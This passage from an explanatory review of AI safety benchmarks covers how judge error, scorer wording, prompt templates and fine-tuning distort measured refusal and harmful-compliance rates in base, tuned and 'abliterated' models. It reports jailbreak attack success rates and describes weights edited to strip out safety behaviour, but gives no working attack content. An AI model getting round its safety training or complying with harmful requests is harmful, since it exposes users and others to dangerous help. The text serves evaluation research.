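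The prompts can also be a poor sample of harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that an earlier study had written to violate companies' usage policies. In some categories, such as adult content, models answered 80 to 94% of the prompts without any attack, but one of these prompts only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, the team considered only one a request that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model could produce campaign material, so answering "yes" might not break any rule.

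### How judge errors change the score

Let *α* (alpha) be the true probability that a response is harmful by the chosen criterion. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it marks as harmful, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmful. A fraction *α* of the responses is harmful, and the judge catches TPR of those. The remaining 1 − *α* is harmless, and the judge wrongly flags FPR of those. The expected score is therefore

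E(score) = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of each system's responses, but it gives one system an expected score of 46% and the other 60%. Those figures imply the following error rates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate (*α*) | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses marked harmful (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
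| Harmless responses marked harmful (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected score | 46% | 60% |

For System A, the judge marks more harmful responses as harmless than harmless responses as harmful, so it undercounts harmful responses. For System B, it does the opposite and overcounts them. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate on both systems would not reveal this difference.

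Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely that both judges often misclassified as harmful compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same study, the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%.

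#### False failures of invariance

The formula for the expected score can also be written as

E(score) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *α*

This is a straight line with intercept FPR and slope TPR − FPR. In the example, both systems have a slope of 0.60, and the whole 14-point gap comes from the intercepts, which are 0.16 for System A and 0.30 for System B. If the two systems represented two groups of models, an analyst would find different scores at the same level of the disposition and conclude that scalar invariance had failed. That would be correct for the judged scores, but the models' behaviour might still be comparable, and a better judge would remove the failure.

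Judge errors can also mimic a failure of metric invariance. Suppose the true harmful-compliance rate depends on the disposition to refuse, *η*, in a straight line, *α* = *τ* + *λη*, where *λ* is negative because a stronger disposition means less compliance. Substituting this into the formula gives

E(score) = [FPR + (TPR − FPR)*τ*] + (TPR − FPR)*λη*

Judge error multiplies the loading *λ* by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR). If the judge is worse at telling harmful from harmless responses in base models than in tuned ones, the base models' loading will look weaker, even if disposition affects behaviour equally in both. Judge errors could also hide a real difference in loadings or intercepts.

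Tests for differential item functioning miss shifts common to all the prompts, so they would not reveal a judge that is too strict with one group of models by a similar amount on every topic.

### Recovering the true rate

Researchers who know the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

*α* = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for System B, so the 14-point gap disappears. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it assumes TPR is greater than FPR, meaning the judge does better than random guessing.

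In practice, nobody knows the error rates exactly. Researchers estimate them by having people label a sample of responses, and the uncertainty in these estimates carries over into the corrected rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance as

[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *α*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *α*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*<sub>0</sub>] / (TPR − FPR)²

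Here *s* is the score, *n* is the number of responses the judge scored, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses people labelled. Running the judge on more responses shrinks only the first term, while the other two shrink only with more human labels.

Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses from each of the two systems, and the judge scores enough responses to make the first term negligible. Each corrected rate then has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, and the difference between the systems has a margin of about 13 points, almost as large as the false gap the correction was supposed to remove. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 1,300 labels per system.

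A weak judge makes the estimate much less precise because the variance is divided by (TPR − FPR)². With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, the same 200 labels would give a single system's rate a margin of error of 34 points.

#### Sharing error rates between models

Estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for every model saves labels, but it can make comparisons between models less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions from a benchmark with known answers, where the judge decided whether responses were correct. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind.

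The judge was far worse at assessing Gemma's responses than Qwen's, with a TPR − FPR of about 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When Fiedler corrected each model's score using the judge's error rates for that model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but its 95% interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Another method starts from the average of each model's human labels and uses the judge only to refine it. This method put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

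Fiedler studied correctness, but the same algebra applies to harmfulness. Base, tuned and safety-stripped models may well differ more in style than Gemma and Qwen do, so a correction that uses error rates from tuned models could make a comparison with base models worse.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that a judge can perform well overall and still be hard to correct. Crayton asked six recent models about invented films, cities and scientists, and compared how often they made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. The automatic scorer had an F1 score of 0.916. (F1 averages the share of flags that are correct and the share of responses deserving a flag that get one.) But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompt conditions. Crayton had labels for only 48 responses per condition, so chance could explain this spread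 (*p* = 0.11).

For one pair of conditions, correcting the automatic scores gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Crayton also had another language model, rather than people, label all 300 matched pairs of responses directly, which gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. When a comparison involves only a few hundred responses, labelling all of them carefully may be a better use of effort than estimating a correction, provided the labels are trustworthy.

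### Judges that do worse on some models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with people to find out how much the judges' accuracy depends on which model wrote the responses. The study sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, to four open models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B) using five methods, from plain requests to automated attacks.

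People labelled 6,642 of the responses on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted any response rated 3 (partial compliance) or higher as harmful. The labellers assessed whether the model was going along with the request, not whether its instructions would work, so factually useless help could count as harmful. This comes closer to measuring disposition than *SORRY-Bench* does, because failed attempts do not automatically count as refusals.

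The main test used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for each combination of model and method, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On plain requests, the judge that comes with HarmBench correctly classified only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of the larger Gemma's. Adjusting the judges' cutoffs did not solve the problem. On Llama's responses, another judge, JailJudge, would rate a random harmful response above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

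These figures are worse than a judge's accuracy on an ordinary benchmark would be. To save labelling effort, the team had people label only responses that another automatic judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. People considered 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The sample therefore left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right, and most of it was harmless responses that one judge had already misclassified. Sampling had a similar effect in Crayton's results, where the scorer with an F1 of 0.916 on a balanced sample reached only 0.669 on one weighted towards difficult cases. Because people labelled only flagged responses, *A Coin Flip for Safety* also cannot show how many harmful responses the StrongREJECT judge missed.

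This objection applies less to the difference between models, because the team filtered every model's responses in the same way. The difference is still not very precise, because each combination had only about 137 responses on average. The 13-point gap between Llama and Gemma is only about twice its standard error, and the team could have picked out many other gaps. Across all methods and judges, accuracy was slightly lower for the smaller models.

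Using several judges did not help much. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) instead found low agreement among seven safety judges, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Judges that look for compliance differed systematically from those that classify content by type of harm, so a majority vote depends partly on how many of each type the researchers include.

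False positives are especially damaging when an attack counts as successful if any one of many responses is judged harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 392 about 98% of the time, even for a model that never complies. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the attack with the highest success rate, which tries many variations, dropped to last place after correcting for false positives.

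That correction multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. This removes false positives but does not add back the harmful responses the judge missed, so the result is TPR × *α* rather than the true rate, *α*. For System B in the earlier example, precision is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, so the corrected rate would be 45%, while the true rate is 50%. A comparison between models could still be biased if the judge misses a larger share of harmful responses from one of them.

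High error rates persist in newer benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, uses the best combination of judges its developers tested. Those judges pass 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flag 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. At those error rates, a system that gave hazardous responses 10% of the time would have an expected score of 42%, and one that did so 20% of the time would be expected to score 47%. The developers warn against reading the scores as precise rates. They compare each system with a fixed reference so that shared errors partly cancel, but acknowledge that errors may differ between systems. Such differences are more likely when systems produce unfamiliar kinds of output, and safety-stripped models sometimes produce incoherent text that judges misread.

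### The same responses under different rules

The errors described so far are mistakes judges make in applying a fixed criterion. But benchmarks often use different criteria, or word the same one differently.

Rewording a judge's instructions can change a model's score substantially. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to score the same responses from six models to 400 HarmBench prompts. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions, while GPT-4.1's varied by only about 2 percentage points.

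A stricter wording therefore changes some models' scores more than others, and probably has the most effect on models that give many borderline answers. DeepSeek ranked as the least safe of the six models under every wording, but the order of models with closer scores changed. GLM-5, for example, looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some wordings and safer under others. Most of the variation came from copyright, where the rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with less than 6 in every other category. Zhang had no human labels, so the study cannot show which wording was most accurate.

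#### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the scoring from that of the prompts. They took five benchmarks that all base their harm categories on the usage policies of major AI companies, and split each one into a prompt set and a scorer, which includes the judge model, its instructions, the scale and the cutoff. They then paired every prompt set with every scorer, which gave 25 versions of a safety test.

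The tests covered 13 open models: four ordinary instruction-tuned models, three "abliterated" models (whose weights were edited to strip out safety behavior), and six popular fine-tunes, several of them for medicine or finance. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so differences between scorers on a prompt set cannot come from chance variation in the models' answers.

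The answers to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, show how far apart the scorers were.

| Scorer | Judge model | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate for the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Specific harmful details | 12% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Compliance that violates policy, 4 or 5 on a 5-point scale | 29% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything that raises ethical concern | 35% |
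| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | Specific and convincing help | 45% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Some level of answer | 97% |

The last scorer marked almost everything as unsafe regardless of the prompts used, so its scores barely differed between models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of analyses that depended on differences between models. They warn that judges may need regular recalibration as models give longer and more nuanced answers.

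Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much each model's unsafe rate varied when they changed either the scorer or the prompt set and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. Scorers mattered more for eight of the 13 models. The statistical test gave *p* = 0.05, and they call the result suggestive. The results don't show whether the judge model, the instructions or the cutoff was responsible for the variation across scorers, because the study always changed all three together.

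The gap between scorer and prompt effects was largest for the abliterated and domain models and smaller for the ordinary tuned ones. Scorers have little to disagree about when a model refuses nearly everything, but when it answers, the text may be vague, detailed, hedged or useless, and scorers apply different thresholds. The measured difference between a tuned model and its abliterated version therefore depends heavily on the scorer.

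Scores from JailbreakBench's scorer varied least across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict requirement for specific harmful details. Its generally low scores are probably another reason, because rates near zero have little room to vary. Low variation alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer a scorer. Scorers disagreed most on HarmEval's prompts. Its developers selected them with a toxicity filter, which favours offensively worded prompts over requests with a clearly harmful answer.

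#### Which rankings survive

A strict scorer could lower every model's score without changing their order. The models at the extremes kept roughly the same ranks in every version of the test. Gemma-2 stayed between ranks 11 and 13 of 13, where rank 1 is the least safe, and two of the three abliterated models stayed between ranks 1 and 4.

The middle of the ranking was much less stable, and the three most unstable models were all domain models. One finance model, from WiroAI, moved across nine rank positions depending on the prompts and scorer. The medical model Meditron3 and another finance model each moved across six. A claim that fine-tuning for finance made a model less safe than its neighbours in the ranking could therefore be true under one benchmark and false under another. The claim that a fully abliterated model complies more than a cautious tuned one would hold under any of these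 tests, though the ranks do not show how much more.

#### Agreement by type of harm

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also asked whether benchmarks agree about particular harms, using a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. If every benchmark measures the same attribute under the name "fraud", different benchmarks should rank the models similarly on fraud. Those rankings should also be more alike than a single benchmark's rankings on fraud and on other harms. The table gives the average rank correlation for each comparison, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

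| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
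| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four categories pass, three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 models, differences that small mean very little. The choice of models may also explain much of the high correlations. Any reasonable test would put abliterated models near one end and a very cautious model near the other, which makes rankings look alike. A study of ordinary tuned models alone might find less agreement, even on fraud.

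The results for the last three categories are harder to dismiss. Model rankings from two privacy benchmarks barely match. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by their labels, so part of the explanation may be that "privacy" covers different requests in different benchmarks. Either way, a privacy score from one benchmark cannot replace a score from another.

The pair then read the prompts that the scorers disagreed about most. Some asked how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information, and the scorers differed on whether a general explanation was harmful or only step-by-step instructions were. Others asked how someone might react to the secret collection of their travel history, and some scorers counted ethical reflection as unsafe engagement. On topics like race and politics, models often refused but explained why, and a scorer looking for anything of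 ethical concern could flag the explanation.

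## What does a refusal mean in a base model?

Even a perfect judge can only classify what a model writes, and what a base model writes depends heavily on the text around the request. Developers train a tuned model on conversations marked up in a particular way, and a tester can use the same markup. A base model has no standard format and continues whatever document it receives, so the tester has to write the start of a document in which a reply to the request would come next.

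If the tester puts the label "User" before the request and "Assistant" after it, the document looks like a transcript, and the most likely continuation is what an assistant would say. An opening sentence that describes the assistant as helpful and polite further narrows the range of likely continuations.

Testers can also include examples in the prompt. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that base models rarely gave valid responses. But with four sample responses in the prompt, one of them a refusal, the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B handled both ordinary and unsafe instructions. Adding the instructions that the samples answered made little difference. A refusal rate from such a test partly reflects the tester's decision to include a sample refusal.

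### Refusal rates in base models

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) challenged the common assumption that models learn to refuse only during tuning. They gave 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench to three base models that are now old (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a tuned version of each. They generated the responses without random sampling, always taking the most likely next word. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and read the responses to check this method.

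On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the tuned models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

The harmless requests serve as a control. If the base models had apologised at random, or because they could not follow instructions at all, they would have refused harmless requests about as often as harmful ones. They did not, so the content of the request clearly made a difference. Harmfulness itself may not have been the cause, because the harmless requests came from a general instruction dataset and also differed from the harmful ones in subject and wording.

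The 48% is an average over three models, each with its own prompt format. Qwen's base model worked with the markup of its tuned version. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so the researchers altered the markup until it worked better. LLaMA's tuned version, Vicuna, normally gets an opening description of a helpful and polite assistant, which the researchers left out so that the base model would not pick up too much from the prompt. These choices are sensible, but different ones could have given a different rate. Kissane and colleagues warn that small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot, and advise against relying on the exact figures.

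In a follow-up in the discussion below the post, Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". It refused 100% when Vicuna's description of the assistant was added at the top. Changing only the prompt therefore raised the refusal rate by 87 points, about twice the average gap between base and tuned models in the main experiment.

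Many of the extra refusals were what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't do it. A judge that looks for stock phrases counts these the same as refusals on grounds of harm. The follow-up also doesn't report how often the model refused harmless requests under the longer prompt. If it refused those too, its refusals would not show a particular aversion to harm.

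Later studies have found a wide range of refusal rates. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) also counted stock phrases at the start of responses, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones, while two tuned versions refused 98% and 99% of the harmful prompts. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models on harmful prompts from another dataset, BeaverTails.

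| Base model | Harmful prompts | Refused | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three models | JailbreakBench | 48% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Pythia 12B, labels only | Harmful requests | 13% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Pythia 12B, with description | Harmful requests | 100% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 21% | Du and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 48% | Yu and colleagues |
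| Qwen-2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 35% | Yu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | BeaverTails | 16% | Yu and colleagues |

Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are closely related, yet one refused more than twice as often as the other. They were given different prompts, so the table can't show whether the models themselves differ. Mistral's low refusal rate is also hard to interpret, because a model that often fails to treat a prompt as a request will seldom refuse it. Yu and colleagues used a tuned Mistral in their later experiments because the base version did not reliably follow the instruction format.

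Comparisons between base models also depend on the choice of prompts. In the same study, one judge scored harmful compliance on two benchmarks. Llama-3-8B complied with 50% of HarmBench prompts and 53% of AdvBench prompts, while Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 34% and 7.5%. The gap between the models was 16 points on HarmBench and about 45 on AdvBench.

### Why would a text predictor decline?

ChatGPT transcripts in the training data may explain the style of some base models' refusals, but base models can evidently refuse without them. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were trained after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their data could include such transcripts, and many of their refusals sounded like a chatbot's. LLaMA 1 was trained on web text from before that release, yet it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's came with long moral explanations.

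Developers may also have shaped the data deliberately. After a comment from Lawrence Chan, Kissane and colleagues added a warning that modern pretraining data may be filtered or partly synthetic. Gemma 2's developers had filtered out unsafe text, and Qwen2's had included instructions in the pretraining data, though nobody outside the company knows whether this was also true of Qwen 1.5. Removing unsafe continuations could make refusals relatively more likely. LLaMA 1 is again hard to explain this way, and so is Pythia. One reader could find no source in the Pile for the kind of refusal Pythia gave, and no sign that filtering had produced it.

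*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence from an experiment on pretraining data. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text, tuned them to follow instructions, trained them a little further on mathematics problems, and then measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Using only the safest web pages raised the rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Including unsafe pages rewritten in an educational style lowered it to 33.6%, and adding dialogues in which an assistant declines harmful requests lowered it further to 25.1%. Filtering alone therefore didn't make these models more inclined to refuse, but examples of refusal did. All of these models were tuned before testing, so the effect on base models could differ.

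A third explanation is that a base model refuses because it predicts what an assistant would say, and assistants often turn down harmful requests. One reader of the post remarked that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, suggested that many refusals come from a very common phrase online, in which people say they are sorry, can't help and don't know how to. This would explain the incompetent refusals.

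Prediction also explains the Pythia result better than the other two accounts do. Pythia's training data stayed the same when the prompt changed, so the data alone cannot explain the jump from 13% to 100%. The explanations are still compatible, because the prompt indicates that an assistant is about to speak, and the training data determine what sort of assistant the model predicts.

Tuning makes an assistant the default character that a model plays across many prompts. A base model can continue a transcript of a cautious assistant, a careless one or a criminal, depending on the prompt. Its refusal rate therefore describes the model and the prompt together, and it is unclear which prompt, if any, reveals the model's own disposition.

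In the formula for the rate of declining, *r* = *t* × (1 − *g*), a template could affect *t* (treating the text as a request), *g* (going ahead) or both. Suppose Vicuna's description only increased *t*. The 100% refusal rate with the description requires *g* = 0, so *g* would also have been 0 with the plain labels, and *t* only 0.13. Pythia would then have declined every harmful request it recognised, but recognised few of them with the plain labels. This is consistent with the nonsense it often wrote with those labels. If Pythia in fact treated far more than 13% of the prompts as requests with the plain labels, the description must also have changed *g*, and with it the disposition that the test is supposed to measure.

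### What a shared "refusal direction" can show

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, state that base models do not refuse harmful requests. This seems to contradict the rates above, but they gave the base models each instruction with no template in front of it, so little in the prompt would lead the models to write as an assistant. Their experiment examined the models' internal activity and did not measure how often base models refuse.

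As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations. The difference between the average activations for harmful instructions and for harmless ones gives a direction in the space of possible activations. In tuned models, this direction is closely connected with refusing. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from four tuned models and compared it with the activations of the corresponding base models. The base models' activations aligned closely with it for harmful instructions and only weakly for harmless ones, much as in the tuned models. They concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that tuning puts it to use for refusal.

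This is good evidence that base models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but weaker evidence about refusal. The direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless text, so a base model could match it just by recognising that a passage is about crime. Base and tuned models may therefore share the step of recognising harm, but the score depends on what each model does next.

Experiments by An and colleagues also suggest that models learn to recognize unsafe requests during pretraining. The team fine-tuned base models on responses without the instructions, and mixed refusals into the training data. The models then rejected unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on requests paired with refusals. No training example had paired a harmful request with a refusal, so the models must have used what they had learned in pretraining to determine which requests to refuse. The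 refusals did explain which rule a request had broken, so the training still gave some guidance about what to reject.

Researchers can test what a direction does by adding it to a model's activations. When Kissane and colleagues added refusal directions from base and tuned models to the base models' activations, the base models refused over 88% of harmful requests and began refusing harmless ones too. For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers concluded that tuning strengthens a mechanism the base model already uses. In LLaMA 1, however, the direction from the base model often produced incompetent refusals, and tuning seemed to have added something new.

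Du and colleagues studied transfer from base to tuned models and found much less in common. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's refusal direction had very little similarity to those of two tuned versions, but a direction that separates true from false statements was nearly the same in all three models. The partly tuned version had learned only from example responses, while the fully tuned one had gone through every stage of training. The table shows how many of 100 harmless requests each model refused after the researchers added a refusal direction.

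| Direction added | Base model | Partly tuned | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| From the base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| From the partly tuned model | Not reported | 100% | 98% |
| From the fully tuned model | Not reported | Not reported | 100% |

The base model's direction had a strong effect on the partly tuned model but almost none on the fully tuned one. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction. They report the same pattern for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, in which Kissane and colleagues had found a shared mechanism. The two findings are compatible, since a tuned model's direction can work in a base model even if the base model's direction fails in the tuned one. The low similarity between the directions may also exaggerate the difference, because Du and colleagues chose the most effective direction for each model separately, and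 these could come from different layers.

A shared representation would help in comparing scores but would not be enough. On Borsboom and colleagues' account, a measure is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes differences in the scores. A common internal signal of harmfulness makes such an attribute more plausible in both kinds of model. It does not establish how strongly the signal affects responses (the loading) or how often a model declines at a given signal strength (the intercept). The lack of a common direction would not show that the scores can't be compared, because models could decline for the same kinds of reasons while representing them differently.

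### Benchmarks that score continuations

Another approach is to test base models on continuing text, which is what they normally do. Maini and colleagues built a test set called JB-Completions by rewriting harmful requests from existing datasets as the beginnings of texts, then measured how often a model's continuation was unsafe. The rate was 44% for their standard base model and 11% for a model with safety measures built into its pretraining. Those measures included filtering, educational rewriting, refusal dialogues, lessons about ethics, and a special tag that marked unsafe passages.

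The test avoids the problem of getting a base model to act as an assistant, but it measures how often the model produces harmful content rather than how often it refuses. An unfinished text is not a request, so there is nothing to refuse. A continuation might be safe because it turns into a warning, drifts off the subject, or is too incoherent to be harmful.

The score can also fall when safety judgements are added to the pretraining text. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, inserted short judgements at regular intervals. If a passage was unsafe, they labelled it unsafe and ended the document there. On JB-Completions, their standard base model gave unsafe continuations 9.89% of the time, compared with 2.92% for the model trained with safety judgements and 1.01% for a version whose judgements also included hints about how the passages connect.

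Such a model can write the start of a harmful passage, label it unsafe and stop. This is a safety benefit and in some ways resembles a refusal. But a judge that checks for stock phrases would find no refusal, and one that checks for harmful content might pass or fail the response depending on how much the model wrote before stopping.

The scores from the two studies are also hard to compare. Both used JB-Completions and models with 1.7 billion parameters and the same architecture, yet the standard model scored 44% in Maini and colleagues' study and 9.89% in Li and colleagues'. The second score is even slightly lower than that of Maini and colleagues' safety-trained model. The studies used different kinds of training text, and Maini and colleagues' safety-trained model had seen six times as much text as Li and colleagues' models. More training may have made it better at producing coherent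 text, including harmful text. The studies may also have judged the continuations differently.

#### Why the scores do not convert to a chat scale

Neither study provides a usable link between a score of 44% or 11% on continuations and scores on an ordinary refusal benchmark. Researchers could establish one by giving the same models both tests or by including anchor items in both.

After Maini and colleagues tuned their models on data that included refusals, every model complied with almost none of the harmful requests in four standard benchmarks. The models with base scores of 44% and 11% both had chat scores near zero, so the original difference can't be recovered from the chat scores.

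The base test may have detected a difference that persisted after tuning but which the chat test was too easy to reveal. When the researchers trained the tuned models further on mathematics problems, the standard model's compliance rate nearly quadrupled, while that of the safety-pretrained models rose only slightly.

Li and colleagues found that a lower rate of unsafe continuations before tuning does not always lead to more refusals afterwards. They took a model with safety judgements in its pretraining data and tuned it in the ordinary way, without such judgements. In three adversarial tests, it complied with harmful requests at least as often as the standard model (65% against 64%, 22% against 21%, and 60% against 36%). They attribute this to the large difference between pretraining text and tuning data.

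They also ran JB-Completions on tuned models, which in principle gives base and tuned models shared items. But the tuned models all scored close to zero, so there was again too little variation to estimate a link. Identical wording doesn't make these prompts good anchors either, because a base model continues an unfinished sentence as a document, while a tuned model that receives it in the user's turn may treat it as a request for help.

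### Which level of invariance is in doubt?

Even configural invariance is uncertain. The share of harmful requests a model declines may mostly reflect one disposition in tuned models, but in base models it also depends on whether the model writes as an assistant at all, which probably varies a great deal among them. This variation would affect responses to every prompt, so a single latent variable could fit the scores very well even if it was mainly the ability to follow a chat format.

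Scalar invariance is at least as doubtful. The Pythia result shows that changing the template can move a base model's score across almost the whole scale, and tests for differential item functioning cannot detect a shift common to all the prompts.

Metric invariance is hard to assess from the existing results. Base models' refusal rates vary widely, but the tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B refused almost everything, and scores that barely vary provide little information about loadings.

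An analyst could pair each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one and measure how often base and tuned models treat the harmless one as a request. If a model is equally likely to treat the harmful one as a request, that rate is an estimate of *t*, and the share of recognised requests that the model declines is 1 − *g* = *r*/*t*.

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B declined 21% of harmful prompts. If it recognised all of them as requests, its refusal rate on recognised requests was also 21%. If it recognised only 30% of them as requests, that rate was 0.21/0.30, or 70%. A tuned version that recognises every request and declines 98% would have a rate 77 percentage points higher in the first case and 28 points higher in the second.

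The coding would need at least four categories: declining because of harm, declining because of inability, attempting the task, and doing something else. Li and colleagues scored refusal and compliance separately because their small models often did neither. In one adversarial test, their standard tuned model failed to refuse about 90% of the time but complied only 21% of the time, so more than two thirds of its responses were neither refusals nor harmful compliance. Base models would probably respond this way at least as often.

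The researchers should also choose several templates in advance and use all of them with both base and tuned models. Otherwise a difference in format could look like a difference between the models. If *r*/*t* stays about the same for a base model across templates, the format mostly affects whether the model recognises a request, and an analyst can correct for that effect. If *r*/*t* changes as much as Pythia's raw score did, a base model has no single refusal rate to compare with a tuned model's, and researchers should report a separate rate for each prompt format.

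With enough independently trained base models, researchers could then test the structure, loadings and intercepts, in that order. They should include the harmless twins in the statistical model to separate the tendency to answer as an assistant from the disposition to decline harmful requests.

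## What does compliance mean after fine-tuning or the removal of safety training?

A base model's refusal rate depends partly on whether the model treats a prompt as a request. Instruction-tuned models usually do, but further training can make this less reliable, even when the new data are harmless and nobody intends to change how the model handles harmful requests.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models on five harmless datasets, one of general instructions and four with checkable answers. After each of five passes through the data, the models responded to 1,840 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and three other sets. The team used Llama Guard, a classifier that detects unsafe content, to judge the responses.

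The table shows the harmfulness rate of each original model and of the version that became most accurate on each checkable task.

| Model | Original | School mathematics | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | True-or-false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
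| Qwen 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

Both Qwen models scored as far less safe after fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, but much of that change is probably a measurement error. When the researchers read the responses, they found that models trained to answer with one letter often did so on the safety prompts too, and Llama Guard classified many of these letters as unsafe.

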